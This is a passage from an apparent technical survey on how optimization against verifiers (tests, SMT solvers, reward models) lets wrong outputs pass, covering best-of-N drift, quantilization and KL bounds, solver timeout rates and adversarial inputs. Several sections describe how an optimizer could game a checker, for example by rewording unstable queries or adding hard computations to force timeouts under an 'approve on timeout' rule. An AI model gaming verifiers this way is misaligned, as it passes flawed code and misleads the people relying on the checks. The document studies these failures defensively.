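Across a mixture of tasks, the average submission gets worse. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. They used HumanEval's own tests as the verifier and HumanEval+, which has many more tests per task, as the source of truth. One wrong program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to integers. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

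They found that the more attempts a model gets, the larger the share of its accepted programs that are wrong. The model passes the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where accepted programs are more often wrong. In their values for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. The model's programs are correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. About 16% of accepted programs are wrong with one attempt per task, and 28% are wrong with unlimited attempts. Among programs that first pass on the fifth attempt, about 63% are wrong.

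This is drift as defined earlier, because a growing share of submissions are programs that the tests wrongly accept, even though neither the generator nor the tests change. In this example, no number of attempts can push that share above 28%. The size of the drift varied by model, rising steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not identify why. They also calculated that if a wrong submission does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is at most five for each of the four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison, even if computation is free.

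### How far selection can raise a probability

The strongest guarantee of transfer comes from a simple counting argument. Let A be any set of outputs, such as flawed programs on which the verifier times out. Let P(A) be the probability that a single draft is in A, and Q(A) the probability that the submitted output is. Under best-of-N the submitted output is one of the N drafts, so it can be in A only if at least one draft is. The probability of that is at most N times P(A), so

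Q(A) ≤ N · P(A).

The bound holds for every verifier, including one that scores members of A above everything else. If one draft in a million is in A, best-of-100 submits a member of A at most once in 10,000 times. Selection therefore makes members of A at most 100 times more frequent, and a known limit like this is what someone needs to defend relying on statistics from ordinary drafts.

But P(A) has to be measured on the generator's own drafts, so a timeout rate for human-written programs doesn't qualify. Being 95% confident that P(A) is below one in 10,000 would require examining about 30,000 drafts and finding no member of A. Even if P(A) is below that bound, the only guarantee is that best-of-100 submits a member of A less than 1% of the time. Checking that many drafts for timeouts just takes computing time, but checking them for flaws that the verifier misses requires another way to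 recognize those flaws.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a selection method with this kind of guarantee built in. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by a score, but instead of taking the best, it draws at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, states that drawing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% at most 100 times. These limits hold because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, which Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. The top fraction has total probability q, so restricting the draw to it divides each remaining action's probability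 by q.

A quantilizer with q = 1% therefore has the same cap as best-of-100, but it always picks from the top 1%, while best-of-100 does so only 63% of the time. According to MIRI, quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep the cost within its limit.

The limit on expected cost holds only if the hidden part of the outcome is never a benefit. Carey shows that it fails if hidden benefits can be unlimited, because rare large harms and benefits can cancel out in the base distribution, and the quantilizer might select only the harms. The cap on probabilities is unaffected. Carey also tested approximate quantilizers, trained on human play, in three simulated tasks with a misleading score. In one, a pinball game, a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true goal than systems trained to maximize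 the score. Only the strictest quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation of the human players, and only in one task.

Repeated selection weakens both caps. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the same problem affects program search. A search might write two variants of a program, keep the one the verifier scores higher, write two variants of that one, and continue for ten rounds. Each round can double the probability of a given choice, so an outcome that depends on all ten choices can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as if the search had picked variants at random. Best-of-20 sampling also writes 20 variants, but it can make an outcome at most 20 times as likely.

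### Why a limit on KL divergence guarantees much less

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning often penalize its KL divergence from the original model. This is the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over outputs x of the new model, where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of x under the original and the new model. The unit is the nat. To see what a small KL divergence implies for a set A, sort outputs only by whether they are in A, which cannot increase the divergence. This gives

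KL ≥ Q(A) ln(Q(A)/P(A)) + (1 − Q(A)) ln((1 − Q(A))/(1 − P(A))).

The terms that involve only Q(A) add up to at least −ln 2, and the term with 1 − P(A) is never negative. Rearranging what is left gives

Q(A) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/P(A)).

Best-of-N has a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N when no two scores tie, which is about 3.6 nats for N = 100. With P(A) = 10⁻⁶, the bound is (3.6 + 0.7)/13.8, or about 31%, compared with 0.01% from the counting argument.

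The looseness comes from KL divergence itself, not from the proof. Because KL divergence averages a logarithm, a model can make a few outputs hundreds of thousands of times as likely while the divergence stays modest. For example, a model that produces members of A 30% of the time and otherwise behaves like the original has a KL divergence of about 3.5 nats from it.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses an intermediate measure, the average of the ratio Q(x)/P(x) itself over the new model's outputs. If that average is at most β, the new model's probability of A is at most P(A) + √(P(A)(1 − P(A))(β − 1)). The table applies each limit to an event with an initial probability of one in a million, using the values for best-of-100.

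| Quantity with a limit | Its value for best-of-100 | Highest possible Q(A) if P(A) = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio Q(x)/P(x) | 100 | 0.01% |
| Average ratio | about 50 | 0.7% |
| Average logarithm of the ratio (KL) | about 3.6 nats | 31% |

Best-of-100 itself satisfies the first limit, so its risk is at most 0.01%. The last row matters for a trained model if only its KL divergence has been measured.

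*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what reinforcement learning would converge to in an ideal case. If the reward is a pass/fail verdict and the weight on the KL penalty shrinks toward zero, the best possible model produces only the original model's accepted outputs, in their original proportions. The cap on how much more likely any output can become is then 1/s, where s is the original model's acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts one output in a million on some task, the cap is a million, which is too high to stop very rare outputs from becoming common. Actual training may not reach this ideal, so experiments are needed to find out what it does to rare outputs.

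### What light selection reveals about heavy selection

Many verifiers return a score, and the user chooses the threshold for acceptance. Each threshold has its own false acceptance rate F and true acceptance rate T. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots T against F for all thresholds, from the lower left, where the verifier accepts almost nothing, to the upper right, where it accepts everything.

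Dorner and colleagues prove that for a single question, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on N, the generator's accuracy p and the verifier's ROC curve. For N = 2, the accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p)A, where A is the area under the curve, or the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. With p = 0.5 and A = 0.9, best-of-2 is right 70% of the time.

As N grows, the area stops mattering. Selection reaches ever higher scores, where the verifier accepts hardly any wrong answers, and the accuracy approaches

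gp / (gp + 1 − p),

where g is the slope of the curve at its lower left end. This is the precision formula again, with g in place of τ/f. With p = 0.1, a slope of 9 leads to 50% accuracy and a slope of 81 to 90%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, the accuracy approaches 100%. Repeated drawing with an ever stricter threshold leads to the same limits.

Accuracy under heavy selection cannot be predicted from accuracy under light selection without further assumptions, because the two depend on different parts of the curve. Proposition 3 in *ROC-n-reroll* states this for drawing repeatedly until an output passes a threshold. Even if accuracy is known exactly at every amount of compute up to some limit, some verifiers that fit those observations have accuracy that eventually falls to zero, and others have accuracy that rises to 100%. A similar result holds for best-of-N,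 except that the verifiers fit the observations to within any chosen error rather than exactly.

Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains a particular mistake that the verifier scores above everything else. By the counting bound, best-of-10 selects such a draft at most 0.1% of the time, which a test could easily miss. Best-of-100,000 selects one almost every time.

A milder assumption is that a higher score never indicates a lower chance of being correct. The ROC curve is then concave, and the accuracy of best-of-N cannot fall as N grows. Accuracy could still level off immediately or climb to 100%, so observations give a lower bound on accuracy at larger N but no useful upper bound. The mistake in the example violates this assumption at the highest scores, where a small sample contains no data.

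Dorner and colleagues checked the formulas on individual questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using 1,000 scored answers per question, and the predictions closely matched the results. On one question, several verifiers performed almost identically up to best-of-3 and then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, a small and a large Qwen3 model did equally well as verifiers under light selection but differed under heavier selection.

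### Forecasts that succeed anyway

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, makes the kind of forecast that these results seem to rule out. It uses a small pilot of labeled drafts for each task to estimate how p, τ and f vary between tasks, then applies the success formula to predict results for many more drafts. With a simulated verifier and 32 pilot drafts per task, its predictions for up to 8,192 drafts were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the same pilots. With a real verifier (the public tests of the CodeContests programming tasks) and pilots of 8 to 64 drafts, the average error was 2.13 points for SPLIT and 2.77 for the power law.

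The two results are compatible because Iyengar's forecasts rely on assumptions that Dorner and colleagues don't make. In the cases where the forecasts succeeded, the verifier only accepts or rejects, and the method submits a random accepted draft. Generating more drafts therefore doesn't shift the selection toward higher scores, and a pilot already samples the relevant part of the verifier. When Iyengar submitted the highest-scoring draft on real software-repair tasks with up to 16 attempts, SPLIT had an error of 3.28 points, compared with 1.58 for the power law. SPLIT's forecast depended heavily on what he assumed about the highest scores. Replacing the measured tail of the scores with a bell curve turned a 5-point overestimate into a 7-point underestimate.

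The forecasts also need an assumption about how tasks vary. If the verifier rejects all 32 pilot drafts for a task, its acceptance rate on that task might be zero or one in a thousand. That difference determines whether anything gets submitted after 8,192 drafts. SPLIT handles this by fitting a smooth distribution of rates across all tasks. The simulated verifier's rates came from a distribution of much the same form, so the 1.9-point error is less impressive than the other one. The forecast is also an average over tasks, so errors on individual tasks can partly cancel, whereas the impossibility results concern one question at a time.

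Finally, SPLIT assumes that drafts for the same task are independent and that the pilot comes from the generator people will use. Iyengar used a pool of 175 software agents, without a verifier, to test what happens when the second assumption fails. When small pilots contained only the oldest agents, every method badly underestimated how many tasks the later agents would solve.

An error of two percentage points is small for someone deciding how many drafts to generate. It matters more on CodeContests, where success rates in Iyengar's budget experiments ranged from about 3% to 15%. A forecast can also be within two points of the truth and still miss a failure that happens once in a thousand submissions.

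### The same tests with a different generator

Changing the generator can change the false acceptance rate even when no one selects outputs for approval. Stroebl and colleagues compared models of different ability on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a similar set of Python tasks. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because their accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect.

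Iyengar reanalyzed these programs and found that the false acceptance rate rises with ability. On HumanEval+, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, the lowest rate among 17 models, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, the highest. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and this rate was 0.97. He calls the result a replication. It seems to point the other way because Stroebl and colleagues divided the number of wrong programs accepted by all accepted programs, while Iyengar divided it by all wrong ones. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 87%, with false acceptance rates of 1.5% and 31% and τ = 1. By the precision formula, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 96% of the strong model's. The strong model does better because it makes so few mistakes, even though the tests miss a much larger share of them.

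Iyengar's measure is more relevant to the transfer claim. On the same tasks and tests, the false acceptance rate varies by a factor of 20 between models. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs, which the original tests tend to omit.

Iyengar found a simpler explanation with scored verifiers, which gave a larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong. He compared wrong MATH-500 answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model, using 19 reward models (models trained to score answers). At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When he set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared, and only 9 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. Adjusting the threshold this way requires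 labeled answers from the new generator, and it isn't possible with a test suite that only passes or fails programs.

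## Measurements on human-written programs and formulas

Replacing one language model with another changed a test suite's false acceptance rate by a factor of 20. A solver's timeout rate can vary even more between collections of ordinary inputs, from almost zero to over 60%.

### Rates from competitions and from industry

SV-COMP is an annual competition for program verifiers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the latest round, which had 36,402 tasks in C. Each task consists of a program, a property to check and the expected answer, and each tool gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. CPAchecker, which solved the most tasks of the three medalists, answered 62% correctly, including 930 answers whose supporting evidence no second tool could confirm. It was wrong on four tasks and gave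 no answer on the remaining 38%, because it timed out, crashed, reported "unknown" or failed in some other way.

That average combines very different results for different kinds of program. CPAchecker failed to give a correct answer on 8% of the memory-safety tasks and 52% of the tasks drawn from systems software, such as Linux device drivers and the BusyBox utilities. The systems software tasks are closer to what an engineer would want to verify.

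The leading verifiers rarely approved flawed programs. UAutomizer, the overall winner, called three flawed programs correct. At least 8,122 of the tasks contain a flaw, since CPAchecker correctly reported that many, so UAutomizer's false acceptance rate was below 0.04%. But teams had months to run their tools on the competition's tasks and fix bugs before the final evaluation, so they had fitted the verifiers to these inputs. The scoring also encourages caution, since a correct proof earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. Even so, iekke, a newcomer that finished third in the concurrency category, approved 22 flawed programs among 3,124 tasks.

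Solvers have their own competition, SMT-COMP (2025), with a limit of 20 minutes per formula. On formulas about machine integers and arrays, a type that bounded model checkers often produce, the best solver failed to solve 19 of 7,574, all but one because it ran out of time. On formulas about machine integers alone, the best solver failed to solve 180 of 10,703.

Solvers do much worse on formulas with quantifiers, such as "for every index j, the j-th element is at most m", because they have to guess which of possibly infinitely many values of j matter. In SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025), a division without quantifiers, the solver Yices2 solved all 3,821 formulas. In SMT-COMP's *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025), which allows quantifiers, the winning solver, cvc5, timed out on 2,712 of 4,426 formulas, or 61%.

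A longer time limit may not help much with formulas that combine quantifiers with several data types. SMT-COMP (2025) reports that cvc5 solved 1,479 of 2,520 formulas in one such group, taking an average of two seconds each, and was still running on another 994 after 20 minutes.

Amazon calls SAT and SMT solvers more than a billion times a day, according to Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*. Many of these calls check customers' security settings while the customer waits. Amazon's tool Zelkova translates an access policy into a formula to check, for example, whether the policy makes stored files public. Because policies can contain wildcards, the general problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. Yet the queries typically take between a few hundred milliseconds and tens of seconds.

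Zelkova runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer. If none arrives in time, it treats the files as public, and a security control may then block everyone from accessing them, including the owner's intended users. Amazon's engineers consider even one such new failure after a solver upgrade unacceptable. At a billion calls a day, a timeout rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 timeouts daily. Customers have good reason to want their policies decided, so few of them are looking for a timeout. Whalen mentions a second group of queries, about code and hardware, that are at the limit of what current solvers can handle.

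Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, an earlier industrial success, checks Windows device drivers against rules that Microsoft supplies with the tool. Like Zelkova, it therefore handles a narrow range of questions that experts prepared in advance. Low timeout rates for such tools reflect the particular set of questions as much as the solver.

### Queries that flip when someone rewords them

A solver's success can depend on details that have no bearing on the question. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Mariposa*, using 17,043 queries from six finished verification projects, including a security hypervisor and a key-value store. They altered each query in three harmless ways, by shuffling its assertions, renaming its symbols or changing the solver's random seed. For each method, they ran z3 on 60 variants with a 60-second limit.

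Zhou and colleagues call a query stable if z3 proves at least 95% of its possible variants, unsolvable if it proves fewer than 5%, and unstable in between. They choose the label by applying statistical tests to a sample of the variants. With the newest version of z3 at the time, 2.6% of all queries were unstable, as were 5.0% of those in the worst project. In the two projects where they tried longer time limits, up to 150 seconds, the unstable share hardly changed.

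Some of this instability comes from engineering accidents. Between two versions of z3 released about a year apart, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Zhou and colleagues traced 192 of them to two small code changes, both affecting how z3 orders the parts of an "or" statement. In a follow-up, *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (2024), Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability in existing queries to irrelevant context, meaning facts in the query that the proof doesn't use.

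*Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) applied the Mariposa tool to projects written for Verus, a verifier for Rust. All 363 queries in one project were stable. In another, 5 of 1,472 queries were unstable and 9 were unsolvable.

In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) tested queries that ESBMC had generated from real programs such as the GNU command-line utilities. They shuffled the assertions and allowed 20 minutes per variant. On 100 randomly chosen queries, z3 solved 95% of the variants on average and was unstable on 8% of the queries, while cvc5 solved 83% and was unstable on 6%. On 100 queries selected because at least one solver had timed out on them, z3 solved 43% of the variants and was unstable on 29% of the queries. Among queries that the solvers always finished, slower ones also varied more in running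 time, relative to their average. Instability was thus concentrated among queries near the time limit.

An optimizer that gains from timeouts can easily get them from an unstable query by rewording it at random, without understanding the solver. By definition, more than 5% of an unstable query's variants fail, so 60 random rewordings have at least about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including a failure. If the rule rejects timeouts, an author can instead reword a correct program until the solver accepts it, which does no harm because the proof is valid whatever the variables are called. Most queries in these projects are stable, though, so an optimizer would usually have to change more than the wording to cause a timeout.

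### Developers who rewrite until the solver finishes

All of Mariposa's queries come from finished projects. Zhou and colleagues explain that when a query fails during development, the developer adjusts the specification, the proof or the code until the solver accepts it. Finished projects therefore contain few timeouts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this survivorship bias, their figures probably understate the instability developers face while working on a project.

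Comparing several solvers on the same queries gives an idea of how large the bias is. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a small new solver for program verification and tests it against three others on queries from projects whose developers had used z3. The queries come from the verification tools Verus, Dafny and F*. The table gives the share of queries each solver proved within 60 seconds.

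| Solver | Verus (4,086 queries) | Dafny (11,674 queries) | F* (3,195 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| z3 | 99.8% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| z3, also writing proofs | 97.7% | 66.5% | 97.7% |
| cvc5, also writing proofs | 95.3% | 69.8% | 54.9% |
| Alt-Ergo | 82.8% | 70.4% | 59.3% |
| Sundance, also writing proofs | 90.2% | 73.7% | 56.7% |

On the Dafny queries, z3 left 2% unproved and the other solvers between 26% and 30%. Shah and colleagues point out that z3 can solve these queries because developers would have rewritten any that it could not.

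Survivorship doesn't explain all of the gap. z3 has more mature methods for handling quantifiers, and the people who build Dafny and similar tools tune their formulas to work well with it. Comparing z3 with itself removes some of these differences. When z3 also has to write out proofs, the unproved share of the same Dafny queries rises from 2% to 33.5%. Writing proofs adds work and can require a solver to switch off some optimizations, so this comparison doesn't isolate survivorship either, and on F* the setting makes almost no difference. But the 2% clearly applies only to one solver in one configuration. Even upgrading z3 from version 4.12.5 to 4.16.0 broke proofs in Verus's standard library and in six projects that depend on Verus.

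Selection by developers seems to affect mainly the content of the queries, and their wording only a little. If developers had also kept the wording that z3 handles best, the original queries should run faster than their reworded variants. Zhou and colleagues found that the original's running time is usually close to the median of its variants.

The human-written contest programs in Mahmud and colleagues' study, which had a timeout rate of about 20%, did not go through this process because they were written for a contest judge. The Dafny projects involved a different tool and a different kind of program, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but 20% is a more plausible starting point than 2% for code written without access to the verifier.

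Developers of verified projects optimize for approval by a verifier that rejects timeouts, so timeouts become rare in the code that survives. This is some evidence that optimizing under such a rule makes submissions drift away from timeouts. It doesn't show whether they also drift toward unmodeled cases. Developers may change the specification as well as the code, and a low timeout rate could result from either a clearer proof or a weaker specification.

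### Why ordinary inputs are easy

SAT solvers routinely solve industrial formulas with millions of variables but can fail on random formulas with only several hundred. In their survey of why solvers work, Vijay Ganesh and Moshe Vardi look for a measurable property that industrial formulas have and that provably makes a formula easy to solve. No known property fully meets both conditions.

One candidate is community structure. If we draw a point for each variable and connect two points when their variables appear in the same condition, the points in many industrial formulas form clusters with many connections inside and few between them. Solvers tend to be faster on formulas with clearer clusters, but this is only a correlation. A formula made by combining one hard formula with 99 unrelated easy ones would have excellent community structure and still be as hard as its hardest part.

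Backdoor variables come closer to an explanation. A backdoor is a set of variables whose values, once fixed, let a simple, fast method settle the rest of the formula. A solver given a backdoor of 12 variables needs to try at most 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, however many other variables there are. In a formula that describes a program, the bits of the program's input always form an obvious backdoor, because running the program on a given input determines everything else. For a program that reads a single 64-bit number, that leaves up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, far too many to try. Ordinary programs are easy if a much smaller set is enough, for instance when only a few yes-or-no decisions affect the property in question. The crash hidden behind a hard multiplication in the earlier example is difficult because no such small set is known.

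Treewidth measures how close a graph is to being a tree. A graph's points can be covered by overlapping groups, arranged in a tree, so that the two ends of every connection share a group and the groups containing any one point form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus one, in the arrangement that makes the largest group as small as possible. Many problems that are hard on general graphs can be solved in time that grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the size of the graph.

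A program's control-flow graph shows which instructions can follow which. Mikkel Thorup proved in 1998 that programs without "goto" have control-flow graphs of small treewidth, at most 6 for C. Jens Gustedt, Ole Mæhle and Jan Arne Telle showed in 2002 that Java's labeled "break" and "continue" statements, which can jump out of several nested loops at once, remove any such limit. In Java standard library code without these labels, they measured an average treewidth of no more than 3.

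These results help compilers, for example when they assign variables to processor registers. They explain less about verification, because the formula a verifier solves describes the program's data as well as its control flow. The program with the hard multiplication, for instance, has an almost trivial control-flow graph.

Compilers for ML, a family of programming languages, have a well-understood worst case that people hardly ever meet. An ML compiler works out the type of every expression, even if the programmer states none. This takes exponential time in the worst case, and very short programs can trigger it. For example, let f₀(x) = (x, x), which returns two copies of its input. Then let f₁(x) = f₀(f₀(x)), f₂(x) = f₁(f₁(x)), and so on. The functions f₀ to f₄ return 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 copies, and f₅ returns 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The type that the compiler has to work out grows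 in the same way. A compiler that stores repeated parts only once can handle more of these lines, but its work still roughly doubles with each one.

For years, ML compilers were fast on the programs people wrote, because programmers have no use for a function that returns 4.3 billion copies of its input. A compiler can therefore be consistently fast on human-written code and still be slow on a program only a few lines long.

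### Whether the ease comes from authors or from tasks

These patterns could come from human authorship or from the tasks themselves. People have to understand, explain and repair their own programs, so they may write code whose correctness depends on a short argument, which a solver can often find too. An automated author without this limitation might stop producing such code. But if the patterns come from the tasks, a reasonable solution would be easy to check no matter who writes it, because tasks like sorting a list or checking a password don't require an awkward multiplication.

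Thorup's limit on treewidth applies to every C program without "goto", including one written by an optimizer, because the language imposes it. The average treewidth of the Java programs is well below that limit, but nothing in the language guarantees such a low average.

Mariposa's projects are similarly divided. Two teams built versions of the same security hypervisor, Komodo. One used Dafny, which lets developers state almost anything, and the other used a framework that restricts them to a simpler logic, in which an algorithm can in principle settle every question. Counting only comparable features, 4.27% of the queries were unstable in the first version and 0.52% in the second. Zhou and colleagues caution that the projects differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a restrictive framework can account for much of how easy a program is to verify, whoever writes it. In vWasm, a compiler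 verified with F*, almost no queries were unstable. Its developers attribute this to their own manual work, so this kind of stability depends on authors who want it. The developers turned off automatic reasoning about nonlinear arithmetic, limited their use of quantifiers and guided the solver by hand through the hardest proofs.

Even if the second reading is right, it protects a verifier less than it first appears to. Most tasks would have an easy solution, but an optimizer might not submit it, because any program can also contain a pointless hard computation, like the added line in the complexity argument. An optimizer that gains nothing from timeouts has no reason to add such a computation, so ordinary tasks would keep producing ordinary code. If the approval rule rewards timeouts, the readings differ mainly in how soon hard cases appear. Under the first, they could appear as a side effect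 of nonhuman style, even without any reward for them, while under the second, something has to select for them.

### Code from language models that nobody optimized against the verifier

Code written by language models can help separate the two readings, because the author changes while the tasks can stay similar. *The FormAI Dataset* (2023) contains 112,000 C programs that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote for various tasks, each labeled with the vulnerabilities that ESBMC found. Later work extended the approach to many models. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool's development, the share of programs with security flaws varies substantially with the model and the prompt, but the flaws resemble those in human code, such as writes past the end of a buffer, unchecked arithmetic and misused pointers.

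This similarity is weak evidence for the second reading, because language models learned to program largely from human code and would reproduce human habits even if those habits had nothing to do with the tasks. The dataset also includes only flaws that ESBMC found within its loop bound. A model could make new kinds of mistakes that cause ESBMC to time out or that lie outside the bound, and the labels would not include them.

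Mahmud and colleagues' comparison is more informative about timeouts because it runs the same checker on human and model programs. The models' programs timed out roughly twice as often as the human ones. The gap would probably be smaller if how easy a program is to check depended only on the task. But a coding habit as minor as including that convenience header file could explain the gap.

For best-of-N, this is the right kind of data to collect, because the N-fold bound starts from the rate among the generator's own drafts. But the bound guarantees little when that rate is high. If 40% of a model's drafts time out, independently of one another, and the selector picks a timeout whenever there is one, best-of-3 submits a timeout 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³) and best-of-10 more than 99% of the time. Selection alone causes this increase, without any change in how the model writes its drafts. Training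 the model against the checker changes the generator, so the bound can no longer start from the old rate.

A rate measured on human-written code is still useful as a baseline. If 20% of people's programs time out and 60% of an optimizer's do on the same tasks and machine, that is a reason to examine the optimizer's programs. The baseline doesn't help detect wrong approvals, because they are counted as successes in both sets of figures.

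## Experiments that search for inputs a verifier cannot handle

Researchers who test verifiers reward a search for making the verifier slow or wrong, whereas developers of verified software rewrite their code until the solver finishes. A successful search gives an upper limit on the effort needed to reach a weak point. It is only indirect evidence about an optimizer rewarded solely for approval, because that optimizer might have easier ways to get it, including doing the task properly.

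### An input built to defeat quicksort

Douglas McIlroy's *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (1999) describes a small, clear case. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, the pivot, comparing every other item with it, and then sorting the smaller and larger items separately in the same way. The total work stays low if the pivot usually lands near the middle, because the list then splits into two substantial parts. But if the pivot is always the smallest item, each round removes only that item, and sorting n items takes (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Sorting 100,000 items takes about 2 million comparisons on average if they are in random order, and about 5 billion in the worst case.

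A general-purpose sorting routine gets information about the items only by comparing them two at a time. McIlroy's program supplies the results of those comparisons. The items start without values, and the program assigns them as the sort runs. When the routine compares two items that both lack a value, the program gives one of them the lowest value it has not yet used and treats the other as larger. It tries to give the low value to the pivot, which it guesses from recent comparisons.

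Suppose a sorting routine uses the middle item as its pivot (the left of the two middle items if the number is even) and keeps the remaining items in order. With five items, it first compares the third with the other four, and the third becomes 1. The pivot among the remaining four is the second item, which becomes 2. The next pivots are the fourth and first items, which become 3 and 4, and the fifth item becomes 5. In the original order, the list is 4, 2, 1, 3, 5. Sorting it takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 comparisons, the most this routine can need for five items.

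The search takes a single run of the routine, though a slow one. McIlroy's program doesn't read the routine's source code, whereas the procedure that Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma use against SAT solvers does. But McIlroy's program relies on the routine staying fixed. If the routine picked its pivots at random, the program could still slow down the run whose comparisons it was answering, but the recorded list would be no slower to sort than any other list on the next run.

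Random lists would almost never reveal this weakness. With 20 items, 2¹⁹ of the 20! possible orders are worst cases for this routine, or about two in ten trillion. McIlroy's program finds one every time because it chooses each value to slow the routine down. Someone who just wants a list sorted has no reason to prefer such an order.

### Formulas that slow down one solver

Fuzzing means testing a program on many automatically generated inputs. Joseph Scott, Federico Mora and Vijay Ganesh built BanditFuzz, a fuzzer that looks for formulas on which an SMT solver is slow. It generates formulas from a grammar and uses reinforcement learning to favor the constructs that slow down one chosen solver but not the others. Comparing solvers helps distinguish a weakness in the chosen solver from formulas that are hard for every solver.

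Under "approve on timeout", someone with a flawed program would want the verifier to face slow formulas, much like the ones BanditFuzz rewards. But the program must also do something useful, while BanditFuzz's formulas only have to be grammatical. So it matters whether slow formulas also occur close to the ones that real verification work produces.

Abbasi and Darulova (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers*, looked for cases where a solver took significantly longer on a formula after it had been simplified. They started from formulas that KeY, a verifier for Java, had generated from realistic programs. The formulas concern floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store most fractions, which includes special values such as infinity, two zeros and "not a number". Abbasi and Darulova wrote 51 rules that simplify a formula without changing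 its meaning, for instance by removing the subtraction of a zero. They applied at most two rules to each formula and ran each SMT solver five times on both the original and the simplified version.

One of the formulas states that scaling a rectangle never produces an infinite or undefined value. The rule applied to it replaces the product of a negative number and zero with the zero of the opposite sign. The table shows the average running times for this formula and each solver's largest slowdown anywhere in the study.

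| Solver | Original formula | Simplified formula | Largest slowdown in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| z3 | 9.37 s | 7.30 s | 33.4 times |
| cvc5 | 1.98 s | 1.84 s | 4.5 times |
| MathSAT | 3.40 s | 4.37 s | 5.6 times |
| Bitwuzla | 0.25 s | 0.35 s | 1.8 times |

A slowdown of 33.4 times would push a formula that z3 solves in two seconds past a 60-second limit. The search that found it was very small, with at most two rules per formula and ten runs per solver for each pair of versions. But this was the largest slowdown for the most affected solver. The same simplification typically helped some solvers and hurt others, and formulas that were rewritten more tended to become faster to solve.

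Abbasi and Darulova first considered the public collection of formulas used in the solver competition SMT-COMP. Only 5,067 of its 43,076 floating-point files mention any special value, and they could apply a rule to only 62 of those. Those files were also too easy to be useful, since none took cvc5 or Bitwuzla more than a trivial amount of time. Good competition results on this collection are therefore weak evidence of how well a solver handles special values, which an optimizer could produce just by writing code that divides by zero.

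Abbasi and Darulova extended BanditFuzz to generate floating-point formulas from scratch and found that these exposed far fewer slowdowns than the KeY formulas and their variants. Slow formulas can thus be similar to real ones, so an optimizer that edits working programs can reach them more easily than one that assembles formulas at random. However, the KeY collection is not a typical sample, since Abbasi and Darulova chose it partly because its programs deal with special values.

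### Formulas that a solver answers wrongly

A wrong answer of "unsatisfiable" helps a flawed program under every approval rule, which a slow formula does not. To find such mistakes, a tester has to know the right answer without relying on the solver. In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020) did this by building formulas they already knew to be satisfiable. Their fuzzer, STORM, takes an existing formula, picks values for its variables, and works out which parts of the formula are true under those values. It then combines parts using "and" and "not", keeps the true combinations and negates the false ones. The chosen values satisfy the new formula, so a solver that reports that it is unsatisfiable has made a mistake.

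One of the mistakes they found involves the three conditions "not B", "not (not A and B)" and "A". All three hold if A is true and B is false, but one of z3's simplification procedures caused it to answer "unsatisfiable". When they wrote the same requirement as the single condition "not B and A", z3 answered correctly.

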